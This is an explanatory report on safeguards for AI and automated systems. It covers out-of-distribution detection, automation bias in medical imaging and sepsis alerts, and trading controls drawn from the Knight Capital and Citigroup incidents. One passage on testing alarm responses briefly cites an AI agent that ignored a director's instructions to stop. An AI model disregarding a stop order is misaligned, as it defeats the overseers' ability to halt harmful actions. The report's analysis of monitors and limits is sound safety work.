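Learned models are least reliable on inputs unlike their training data. A common safeguard therefore looks for unfamiliar inputs and passes them to a person or a fallback system. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, though Cheng and colleagues note that the field defines it ambiguously.

A safeguard that flags inputs on which the model has low confidence can miss inputs that make no sense, because the model may be very confident about them. Cheng and colleagues trained models to recognize handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the models assigned a probability of 0.95 or more to a particular digit.

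One remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, and the top score leads by 12 points on a familiar image and by 4 on an unfamiliar one. The usual conversion gives probabilities of 99.999% and 98.2%, which are hard to tell apart. If the detector first divides the scores by 3, the probabilities become 98.2% and 79%, and a cutoff of 90% separates the two images. In the clothing test, dividing by 3 and rejecting anything below 60% filtered out much of the clothing and hardly affected the digits.

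Other detectors examine the activity inside the model. A simple version records the normal range of each internal value and flags anything far outside it, but this can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each fairly ordinary, but few adults have both. A measure called Mahalanobis distance accounts for how the values normally vary together, so it can flag such a combination. Another technique records which internal units are on for each training image and flags any input that produces a new pattern. Designers can allow a few units to differ so that the detector does not flag every small variation.

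All these detectors flag inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, which are not always the inputs it gets wrong. The model may miss a small tumour on an otherwise ordinary scan, and it may correctly read an unfamiliar scan from a new machine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the model misreads 10 of them and 19 of the 950 familiar ones. A detector that flags exactly the 50 unfamiliar scans would get a perfect score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it would catch only 10 of the 29 errors and raise 40 false alarms.

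Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these methods do not measure unfamiliarity properly. A model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains features that separate the two animals. High uncertainty is also a poor sign of unfamiliarity, because a familiar picture can be ambiguous. They conclude that there is no simple fix as long as the detector relies on a model trained only to separate familiar classes.

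Benchmarks show that unfamiliar inputs are much harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of methods on the same sets of images. It measured how often a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. On a large collection of everyday photographs, the best add-on detectors scored about 95% when the unfamiliar images were very different, such as close-ups of textures. When the images showed new objects that resembled the familiar ones, none of these detectors reached 80%. No method was best on every set. Later methods have improved on some of these scores, but a vendor's result on obviously strange images is still weak evidence of how well a detector will catch the less obvious cases that matter in a hospital or on a road.

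The data used to tune a detector raises the same problem as planted errors. Some detectors learn from examples of unfamiliar inputs, and every detector needs a cutoff, which is hard to set without such examples. If the examples are all easy, the cutoff will be wrong for harder ones. A hospital considering such a detector should test it on scans that the hospital's own model has misread and count how many the detector flags.

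### Signs of a weak safeguard

A team can spot some weaknesses without a formal test. The clearest is an alarm that nobody answers, such as the alerts that staff at a trading firm ignored. The team can look up how many alarms someone opened last month, how long that took and how many led to action. If reviewers approve everything within a few seconds, they are probably not checking much. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that an organization may keep human oversight in name after reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to question the AI.

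The response to an alarm may also fail even when the monitor works well, as when the Meta director's agent ignored her instructions to stop. A test that ends when the alarm sounds would miss this weakness. Testers should therefore plant an error in a realistic copy of the system, without warning the people on duty, and time how long it takes to stop the harmful action. They should repeat the test at night, during holidays and after any change to the software or access rights, since any of these can break a step that used to work.

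The hardest weakness to notice is a rise in failures because people trust the check. Engineers may test an update less thoroughly if they expect a monitor to catch its faults, and staff may enter data less carefully if software will review it. If a check catches a share q of failures, its benefit disappears once failures become 1/(1 − q) times as common, which is five times for a detector that catches 80%. The agent that made 1,000 wrong payments a year would then make 5,000, and 1,000 would get through, as many as before the company bought the detector. A team that counts only the errors that get through will learn of the rise late, so it should also count the ones the check catches.

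## Medical diagnosis: review before treatment and errors found later

Medical AI can report disease in a healthy patient (a false positive) or miss it in a sick one (a false negative). A doctor can usually review the result before anyone acts on it, though the time available can range from minutes to months. False positives tend to lead to further tests that expose the error, but after a false negative, doctors may stop looking.

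### How long each failure takes to cause harm

| Failure | Time to harm | What may expose the failure first |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stroke | Minutes | The patient's symptoms, or a doctor's own look at the scan |
| Missed sepsis | Hours, or about one hour once blood pressure has dropped | Worsening vital signs or blood tests |
| Missed cancer | Months | A lump, the next routine scan, or a scan for something else |
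| Wrong positive that leads to surgery | The days or weeks before the operation | More imaging or a biopsy |

A stroke leaves the least time for review, because a blocked artery starts to kill brain tissue within minutes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial in four stroke centres where software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the treatment team by group message. Across 243 treated patients, this made clot removal start about 11 minutes sooner. The trial's designers chose its sample size to measure treatment speed, not recovery.

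If such software misses a stroke, the patient loses those 11 minutes, provided the team still reads the scan as promptly as before. The patient loses much more time if the team has come to assume that an unflagged scan shows no stroke.

Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, allows somewhat more time before treatment. Patients in septic shock are more likely to survive if staff give them effective antibiotics within an hour of noticing low blood pressure, according to *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*.

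A missed cancer usually takes months to show. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 breast cancers found after a clear screening mammogram in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The median time to diagnosis was 239 days. A second doctor can reread a mammogram in minutes, so there is ample time for review, but that doctor may also miss the tumour.

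A hospital sets the date of surgery, so it controls how much time passes between a wrong diagnosis and any harm from the operation. Requiring a biopsy before any operation works like a hold on a payment, because the irreversible step has to wait for evidence that does not come from the AI.

### Why a wrong all-clear is harder to catch

In breast screening, further tests filter out false positives. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for PRAIM, a study of AI in the German screening programme with 463,094 women. Of every 1,000 women screened with AI, radiologists recalled 37.4 for further tests and found cancer in 6.7, so about 31 had a false positive from the AI and radiologists together.

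Doctors found cancer in 64.5% of the biopsies. If they confirmed every cancer by biopsy, they took about ten biopsies per 1,000 women screened. More imaging must then have cleared about 27 of the 31 women without cancer, and a biopsy cleared the other four. The remaining harm to these women was some weeks of worry and, for a few, a biopsy.

Further tests do not prevent every unnecessary operation. A biopsy may correctly find a cancer that would never have caused trouble, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Treating that cancer harms the patient even though neither the AI nor the laboratory made a mistake.

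After an all-clear, by contrast, the hospital usually plans no further test until the next screening. Of the 18 missed breast cancers, eight were found as lumps that someone could feel and one by chance on a chest scan. The other nine were found on extra MRI scans, which those women were having only because doctors already considered them at high risk.

Rereading the same images can catch only some of the misses. *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images. That figure overstates what a second reader would catch, because a tumour is easier to see once you know where it is.

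Patients with a clear result can be checked again with a different kind of test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial in Sweden. An AI picked out 1,315 women who had a clear mammogram but seemed to be at high risk, and researchers randomly offered MRI to some of them. They then counted cancers that appeared between screenings, had grown beyond 15 mm or had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, there were 4.8 such cancers per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without.

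On these figures, MRI avoided one such cancer for every 47 women. But if the two groups were about the same size, the rates correspond to roughly 3 women in one group and 17 in the other, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

### What MASAI showed about missed cancers

The largest randomized test of AI in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, Lancet, January 2026) reports its final results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist, which cut the reading work by 44%.

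The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. This number is the closest measure of how many cancers screening missed, though some interval cancers are new tumours that no reader could have seen.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
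| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got an all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 against 93), based on a rate ratio of 0.88. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, and the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

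The trial did show non-inferiority. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The upper limit of 18% narrowly met that condition.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may overstate how many misses the AI prevented. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

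A second reader adds little on scans the AI rates as low-risk, which is the most useful result for deciding how to divide effort. The trial does not support removing radiologists altogether, because at least one read every scan.

MASAI also shows that evidence about missed cancers takes years to collect. The last women joined in December 2022, and the results came out three years later. A hospital that installs a new version of its AI today may wait up to two years for the interval cancers that would reveal a problem, and it may have replaced that version by then.

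The results may not hold in other settings. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A larger trial in England will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

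### How well doctors catch the AI's errors

The MASAI trial measured how well radiologists and AI perform together. To measure how well doctors catch an AI's failures, researchers have to deliberately show them wrong AI answers. These experiments show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

Sánchez describes the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI. To build trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

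| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested rating was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time, either by accepting the suggestion or by choosing another wrong rating. On the clinical worksheet for the PET/CT model, a failure that reviewers miss this often gets a detection rating of 10, the worst, rather than the 2 the clinic might hope for.

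The figures probably overstate the problem in hospitals. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, they were wrong far more often than a working product's would be, and no patient depended on the answers. The figures still show that experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

An AI can also mislead doctors when it marks nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI's marks. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but this result matters more for safety than the one on wrong suggestions, because an overlooked cancer leads to no further test.

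False positives from AI affect less experienced readers most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the spots that the AI wrongly marked, inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. The most experienced readers were certain 63% of the time in both cases. The inexperienced readers also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with AI, up from 9 without it.

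The same AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found every aneurysm with it but only 69% without it. Many readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little and were not very worried about what it might overlook. Two said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, so a reviewer in that position may notice a failure without stopping it.

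*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examined how radiologists review a first reader's opinion. Either an AI or a radiologist marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women, and four other radiologists then reviewed each case with these marks in view. The reviewers were more sceptical of the AI, with about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

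This extra scrutiny did not make up for a weaker first reader. The AI produced more false positives than the radiologists did. The final decision was correct in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did. The second readers also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct findings.

Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 193 of 394 wrong positives (49%) but only 20 of 52 misses (38%). This suggests that misses are harder to correct, although with so few misses the gap could be due to chance.

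The results may differ because the reviewers had different information about the AI beforehand. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues with five correct examples. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers the AI's accuracy figures and a page on its common failures. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a hospital could give its reviewers the same figures and page at almost no cost.

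General training on AI may not be enough to protect physicians from its errors. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. In a separate experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so replacing the AI with a colleague would not solve the problem.

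Doctors who rely on AI for a task may also become worse at doing it without AI. At four Polish centres, endoscopists working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered only three months before and three months after the introduction, and differences in patients or season may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital cannot assume that its doctors will catch as many errors in five years as they do now.

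### Four ways to arrange the check

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor reads before seeing the AI's answer | Preserves an independent opinion | The doctor may still switch to a wrong answer |
| A second reader checks the result | Can catch errors before the report goes out | Costs time, and readers may miss the same tumours |
| The model declines uncertain cases | Directs doctors to the doubtful scans | Confident errors still get through |
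| The hospital restricts the AI to validated patients and scanners | Prevents errors on unfamiliar cases | Other patients lose the AI's benefits |

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains that doctors who read an image before seeing the computer's marks can search all of it in their usual way, while marks that are visible from the start may change how they search. But people can still abandon their first opinion after seeing the AI's output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and students to judge X-rays of arms and hands before showing them the output of an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

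Some people change how confident they are in a diagnosis without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reconsidered their mammogram ratings after seeing an AI's ratings. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

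The hospital should therefore record the first reader's opinion and also send disagreements to someone else, so that the first reader can't quietly switch. In Kim and colleagues' study, readers looked at the AI's marks first and took 136 seconds per scan, compared with 179 seconds without AI. Having them read the scan before seeing the marks would lose some of that saving.

Second readers are scarce, so it matters which scans they read. A commentary by Yao and Chae (2026), *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. Its researchers estimated that using AI scores to choose which scans need a human reader could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Whether that is acceptable depends on how radiologists use the time saved.

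Radiologists could spend their review time on scans that the AI clears. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated liver cancer screening in which radiologists rechecked the scans where the AI found no lesion or did not recommend a recall. This cut their work by 54.5% while keeping sensitivity non-inferior to the original procedure. Focusing human review on these scans makes sense because false positives will go through another test anyway.

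AI can also serve as the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings after a mammogram was read as clear. That would be a useful gain, but the system still missed most of these cancers.

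An AI can avoid giving doctors doubtful answers by making no prediction in uncertain cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study in which the AI labelled scans as normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and otherwise gave no prediction. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate hardly changed. PRAIM was not a randomized trial, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gain.

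Suppose a model misreads 100 of 10,000 scans and declines the 2,000 it is least sure of, which include 70 of those errors. If a doctor reads the declined scans and gets 56 of the 70 right, errors fall from 100 to 44, leaving aside any new mistakes by the doctor. But 30 of those 44 are on scans the model was confident about, which nobody rechecks. The AI gave a low risk score to eight of the 18 missed breast cancers in women with earlier surgery or clips, so a model that declines only uncertain cases could have passed them as normal.

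The hospital also needs a rule for settling uncertain cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several rules using 130,838 past mammograms. One rule treated an uncertain case as positive if either the radiologist or the AI did. It raised sensitivity from 54.8% for radiologists without AI to 83.9%, and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. This rule can only add positives to the radiologists' own, so the AI's help with their readings probably explains part of the improvement. These radiologists had also missed nearly half the cancers without AI, which left much more room for improvement than in MASAI.

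Restricting an AI's use can prevent failures, but a hospital needs local tests to decide what the restrictions should be. When the Google system ran at 12 British sites without influencing care, the incoming images differed from the earlier ones, and its alarm threshold had to change. Running an AI this way first exposes such problems before they can affect patients. Software should then enforce the restrictions by checking the scanner model and the patient's record, because a busy radiographer may not remember that the hospital never validated the AI for women with implants.

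### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis warnings leave much less time for review. The best-studied ones come from Epic, an American company whose software stores patient records in many hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model before any independent evaluation. Sánchez reports that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

Part of the problem was that the model learned from what doctors were already doing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients when it had all their data, but only 53% when limited to data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If a warning depends on a doctor already suspecting a problem, it comes too late to prompt that suspicion. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023.

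The second version of the sepsis prediction model is clearly better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set each system's alert threshold so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure | Range across the four health systems |
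|---|---|
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% to 26% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 1.9 to 10.3 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians first acted on a suspicion | 1.4 to 7.1 hours |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours | 21 to 35 |

The model flagged fewer than 60% of sepsis cases if every patient is counted. The study left out patients who developed sepsis before they had a blood count, because the model is unreliable in the first hour without one. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model therefore flagged 60% of the other 70%, or about 42% of the total.

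Many warnings also come with much less lead time than the median. At Emory Healthcare, where the median was 1.9 hours, a quarter of the correct warnings came at most 42 minutes before sepsis. In a Thai hospital that used AI alerts, patients waited a median of 46 minutes between triage and antibiotics. If Emory's staff took that long to respond, at least a quarter of the patients with a correct warning would get antibiotics only after sepsis had begun. Treatment would still help them, but less than one would expect from the median lead time.

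The number of false alerts depends on how one counts them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, without tuning it to local patients. Counting each patient once, there were six false alerts for every true one. But the model issues a new score every 15 minutes, and assessing its predictions over time gave 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

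Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden of alerts, but note that it does not make them more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' test, muting for eight hours made the warnings worse. The model's chance of ranking a patient who would develop sepsis above one who wouldn't dropped from 62% to 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Many patients triggered an early false alert, and the mute then blocked the alert they needed later. A hospital could avoid this by letting a sharp rise in the score override the mute, but it would have to test whether that brings back too many alerts.

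Warnings can speed up treatment when someone acts on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a randomized study of 598 emergency patients in which an alert also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the Thai trial, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%.

Evidence on survival is weaker. Among patients flagged by TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cautions that clinicians' response times were not randomized. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognize and treat.

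The Epic model's performance also varies by hospital. Flagging 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or give staff too many alerts. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the first version. Replacing it would be a preventive measure that would probably do more good than asking staff to respond faster to its alerts.

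### Which failures to prevent and which to review

A hospital should not count on anyone noticing in time that an AI has missed a stroke or sepsis. It should reduce misses and also make each one less harmful by never letting an all-clear from the AI delay ordinary care. If the AI can move patients up the queue but not down, a patient it misses loses only the time that an alert would have saved. This limits the harm only as long as staff do not relax their own checks.

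When an AI misses a cancer, there is enough time for a doctor to review the images, but doctors overlook many of the same tumours and may search less carefully when the AI marks nothing. Hospitals should therefore focus first on preventing misses, by validating the AI on their own patients and setting a threshold that misses fewer cancers even if it produces more false positives. Second readings should concentrate on high-risk patients whose images the AI marked as clear. Where the images may not show the tumour, a different test such as MRI is more useful than another reader.

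Review works best for false positives, as long as an independent test comes before any irreversible treatment. Preventing them matters more when the follow-up test is risky, as when doctors thread a catheter into an artery to check for an aneurysm, or when false positives are so common that staff stop responding, as with sepsis alerts.

Prevention is also better for errors that affect a whole group of patients, such as those caused by an unfamiliar scanner. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern, and a device recall comes only after the AI has been in use.

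## Automated trading: limits before an order and alarms after it

Trading firms depend heavily on limits that act before an order reaches the market. An automated trading system can complete more than a thousand trades in a second, while a doctor usually has at least a few minutes to question an AI's answer. The firm also usually has to keep whatever the system has bought.

### The path of an order

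A trade starts with an instruction, such as a customer's request to buy 10,000 shares. At a large bank, the instruction enters an order management system, which can pass it to a trading algorithm. The algorithm splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, often to avoid moving the price, and a router sends them to exchanges. An exchange executes a child order when it finds a matching order. The shares and money change hands at settlement, one or two business days later.

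| Where the order is | What can still stop or undo it |
|---|---|
| Order management system | The firm's software can cancel the whole order |
| Algorithm or router | The firm's software can stop any child orders it has not yet sent |
| Exchange, before execution | The exchange can reject the order, or the firm can cancel it |
| Executed but not settled | The exchange may cancel the trade if the price was clearly wrong |
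| Settled | The firm can usually only trade its way out at the current price |

The day or two before a trade settles gives a firm much less protection than a hold on a payment does. The trade binds both sides as soon as it is executed, and the price at which the firm could get out starts to change immediately.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router made millions of unwanted trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

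The old code, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it in the router. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If it ran again, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was full.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

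From 8.01 am on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks.

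Senior staff saw a large position building in one account soon after the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

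The first email arrived 89 minutes before the first bad trade, which was probably enough time to find the eighth server or switch it off. The emails didn't work as an alarm because nobody at Knight had the job of reading them and acting on them.

Once trading began, people had almost no chance of responding in time. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. These positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute. At that pace, they would have passed the $2 million limit on the account that collected them in about one second. But the limit was not connected to the router, so passing it had no effect.

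An automatic limit on the firm's total position was the most important missing safeguard. A limit of $100 million, for example, would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, it would have lost around $7 million on a $100 million position.

A limit on the size of each order would have done little, because the average execution was for only about 100 shares. Knight had a price limit, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which could have caught the error even though each child order looked normal.

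According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when staff left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened next.

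The trader checked the basket's value in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price data was unavailable, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and continued with the order. A lack of market data also weakened the warning about the basket's total value, which showed only that the system could not find the value. This was a common-cause failure because missing data undermined both checks.

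A pop-up then listed 711 alerts, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, adds that 65 of the alerts came from hard limits and the rest were warnings the trader could override. The trader overrode all of those warnings without reading the full list. A final box showed a total of $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

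| Safeguard | Could the trader override it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits in the order system | No | Stopped $248 billion |
| Warnings in the pop-up | Yes | Stopped nothing |
| Final confirmation | Yes | Stopped nothing |
| Automatic suspensions in the algorithmic system | No, but a monitoring desk could release the orders | Suspended orders worth $163 billion |

The warnings had much better thresholds for catching this mistake than the hard limits did. They appeared for any single order above $50 million and any basket above $100 million. The hard limit on a single order was $2 billion, well above the basket's average order of about $1.3 billion. Even so, the hard limits stopped more than half the basket's value, while the warnings stopped none of it.

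The FCA (2024) counts $255 billion as blocked in total, including $7 billion from seven orders that the algorithmic system could not accept because data was missing or exchanges were closed for a holiday. Those seven orders were stopped more by luck than by controls, since they might have gone through on another day.

The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Because of this schedule and the suspensions, only $1.4 billion of shares had been sold when the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million. The schedule worked as a form of severity reduction, although it is normally used to get a good average price.

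Neither monitoring team caught the mistake before the trader did. The desk that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why European shares were falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake only by opening a risk screen to check a junior colleague's work.

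Citigroup's New York desk introduced a hard limit on the value of a whole basket in 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire $444 billion basket. Citigroup added one in London afterwards, but it will not catch every typing error. One extra zero would turn a $58 million sale into $580 million, still far below $4 billion, so the bank would depend on its other limits to catch the error. Among other changes, Citigroup cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

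### What carries over to AI that trades

Neither case involved a learned model. Knight's router ran ordinary code, and at Citigroup a person made the mistake while the algorithm worked as designed.

The case for hard limits applies well to AI agents, because a limit can stop an order without anyone knowing why the order is wrong. A firm needs limits on both single orders and totals, since Knight's failure consisted of millions of tiny trades and Citigroup's of a few hundred huge orders. An AI agent should not be able to change these limits. An agent that places orders should also not be able to dismiss the warnings, because the error that produced an order could lead the agent to approve it.

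Knight's simplest preventive measure would work less well for a learned model. A second technician could have compared the eight servers and found the one that differed, but this kind of inspection does not reveal a learned model's errors. Firms can still check that they have installed the right version of a model, but this prevents only some of its failures.

Limits on size also miss a kind of error that AI may make more often. Both firms sent orders that were absurd in number or value, but a model that misjudges the market could send orders of a normal size at normal prices and lose money on most of them. A limit on losses can stop this even when the cause is unknown. Knight already had automatic shutdowns based on losses, but only for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

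### The market access rule and the emergency brakes

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges. A broker needs controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed set credit or capital thresholds, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. It must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million.

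The rule did not ensure that Knight followed it. Before the accident, Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the requirements, but they had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They had not asked what would happen if the router itself failed, which is where an FMEA of the router would have started.

British rules also require a kill switch that can immediately withdraw all unexecuted orders, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The switch shortens the response once a person or a monitor has noticed a failure, but it does not detect failures itself. If Knight had disconnected its router after five minutes, its positions would have reached about $740 million, a ninth of their eventual size, assuming they grew at a constant rate. The firm would still have had to sell or buy back those shares, because a kill switch does not reverse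 executed trades.

Exchanges have their own form of severity reduction, the circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move too far. In the US, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, although neither halt applies late in the day. If the fall reaches 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. Exchanges also pause trading in single stocks after sharp moves.

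A circuit breaker responds to prices, so it can miss a failure that ruins one firm without moving the whole market. During Citigroup's error, a broad index of European shares fell just over 4% in five minutes. A fall of that size would not have triggered the American market-wide halt.

Exchanges can also cancel some trades afterwards. American rules for clearly erroneous trades generally allow this only when the price was far from the market price, even if the firm never meant to trade, so a firm can't count on cancellation when a faulty system trades at ordinary prices. The rule protects the other party, which may already have resold the shares.

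| Measure | Main role | What it can miss or leave behind |
|---|---|---|
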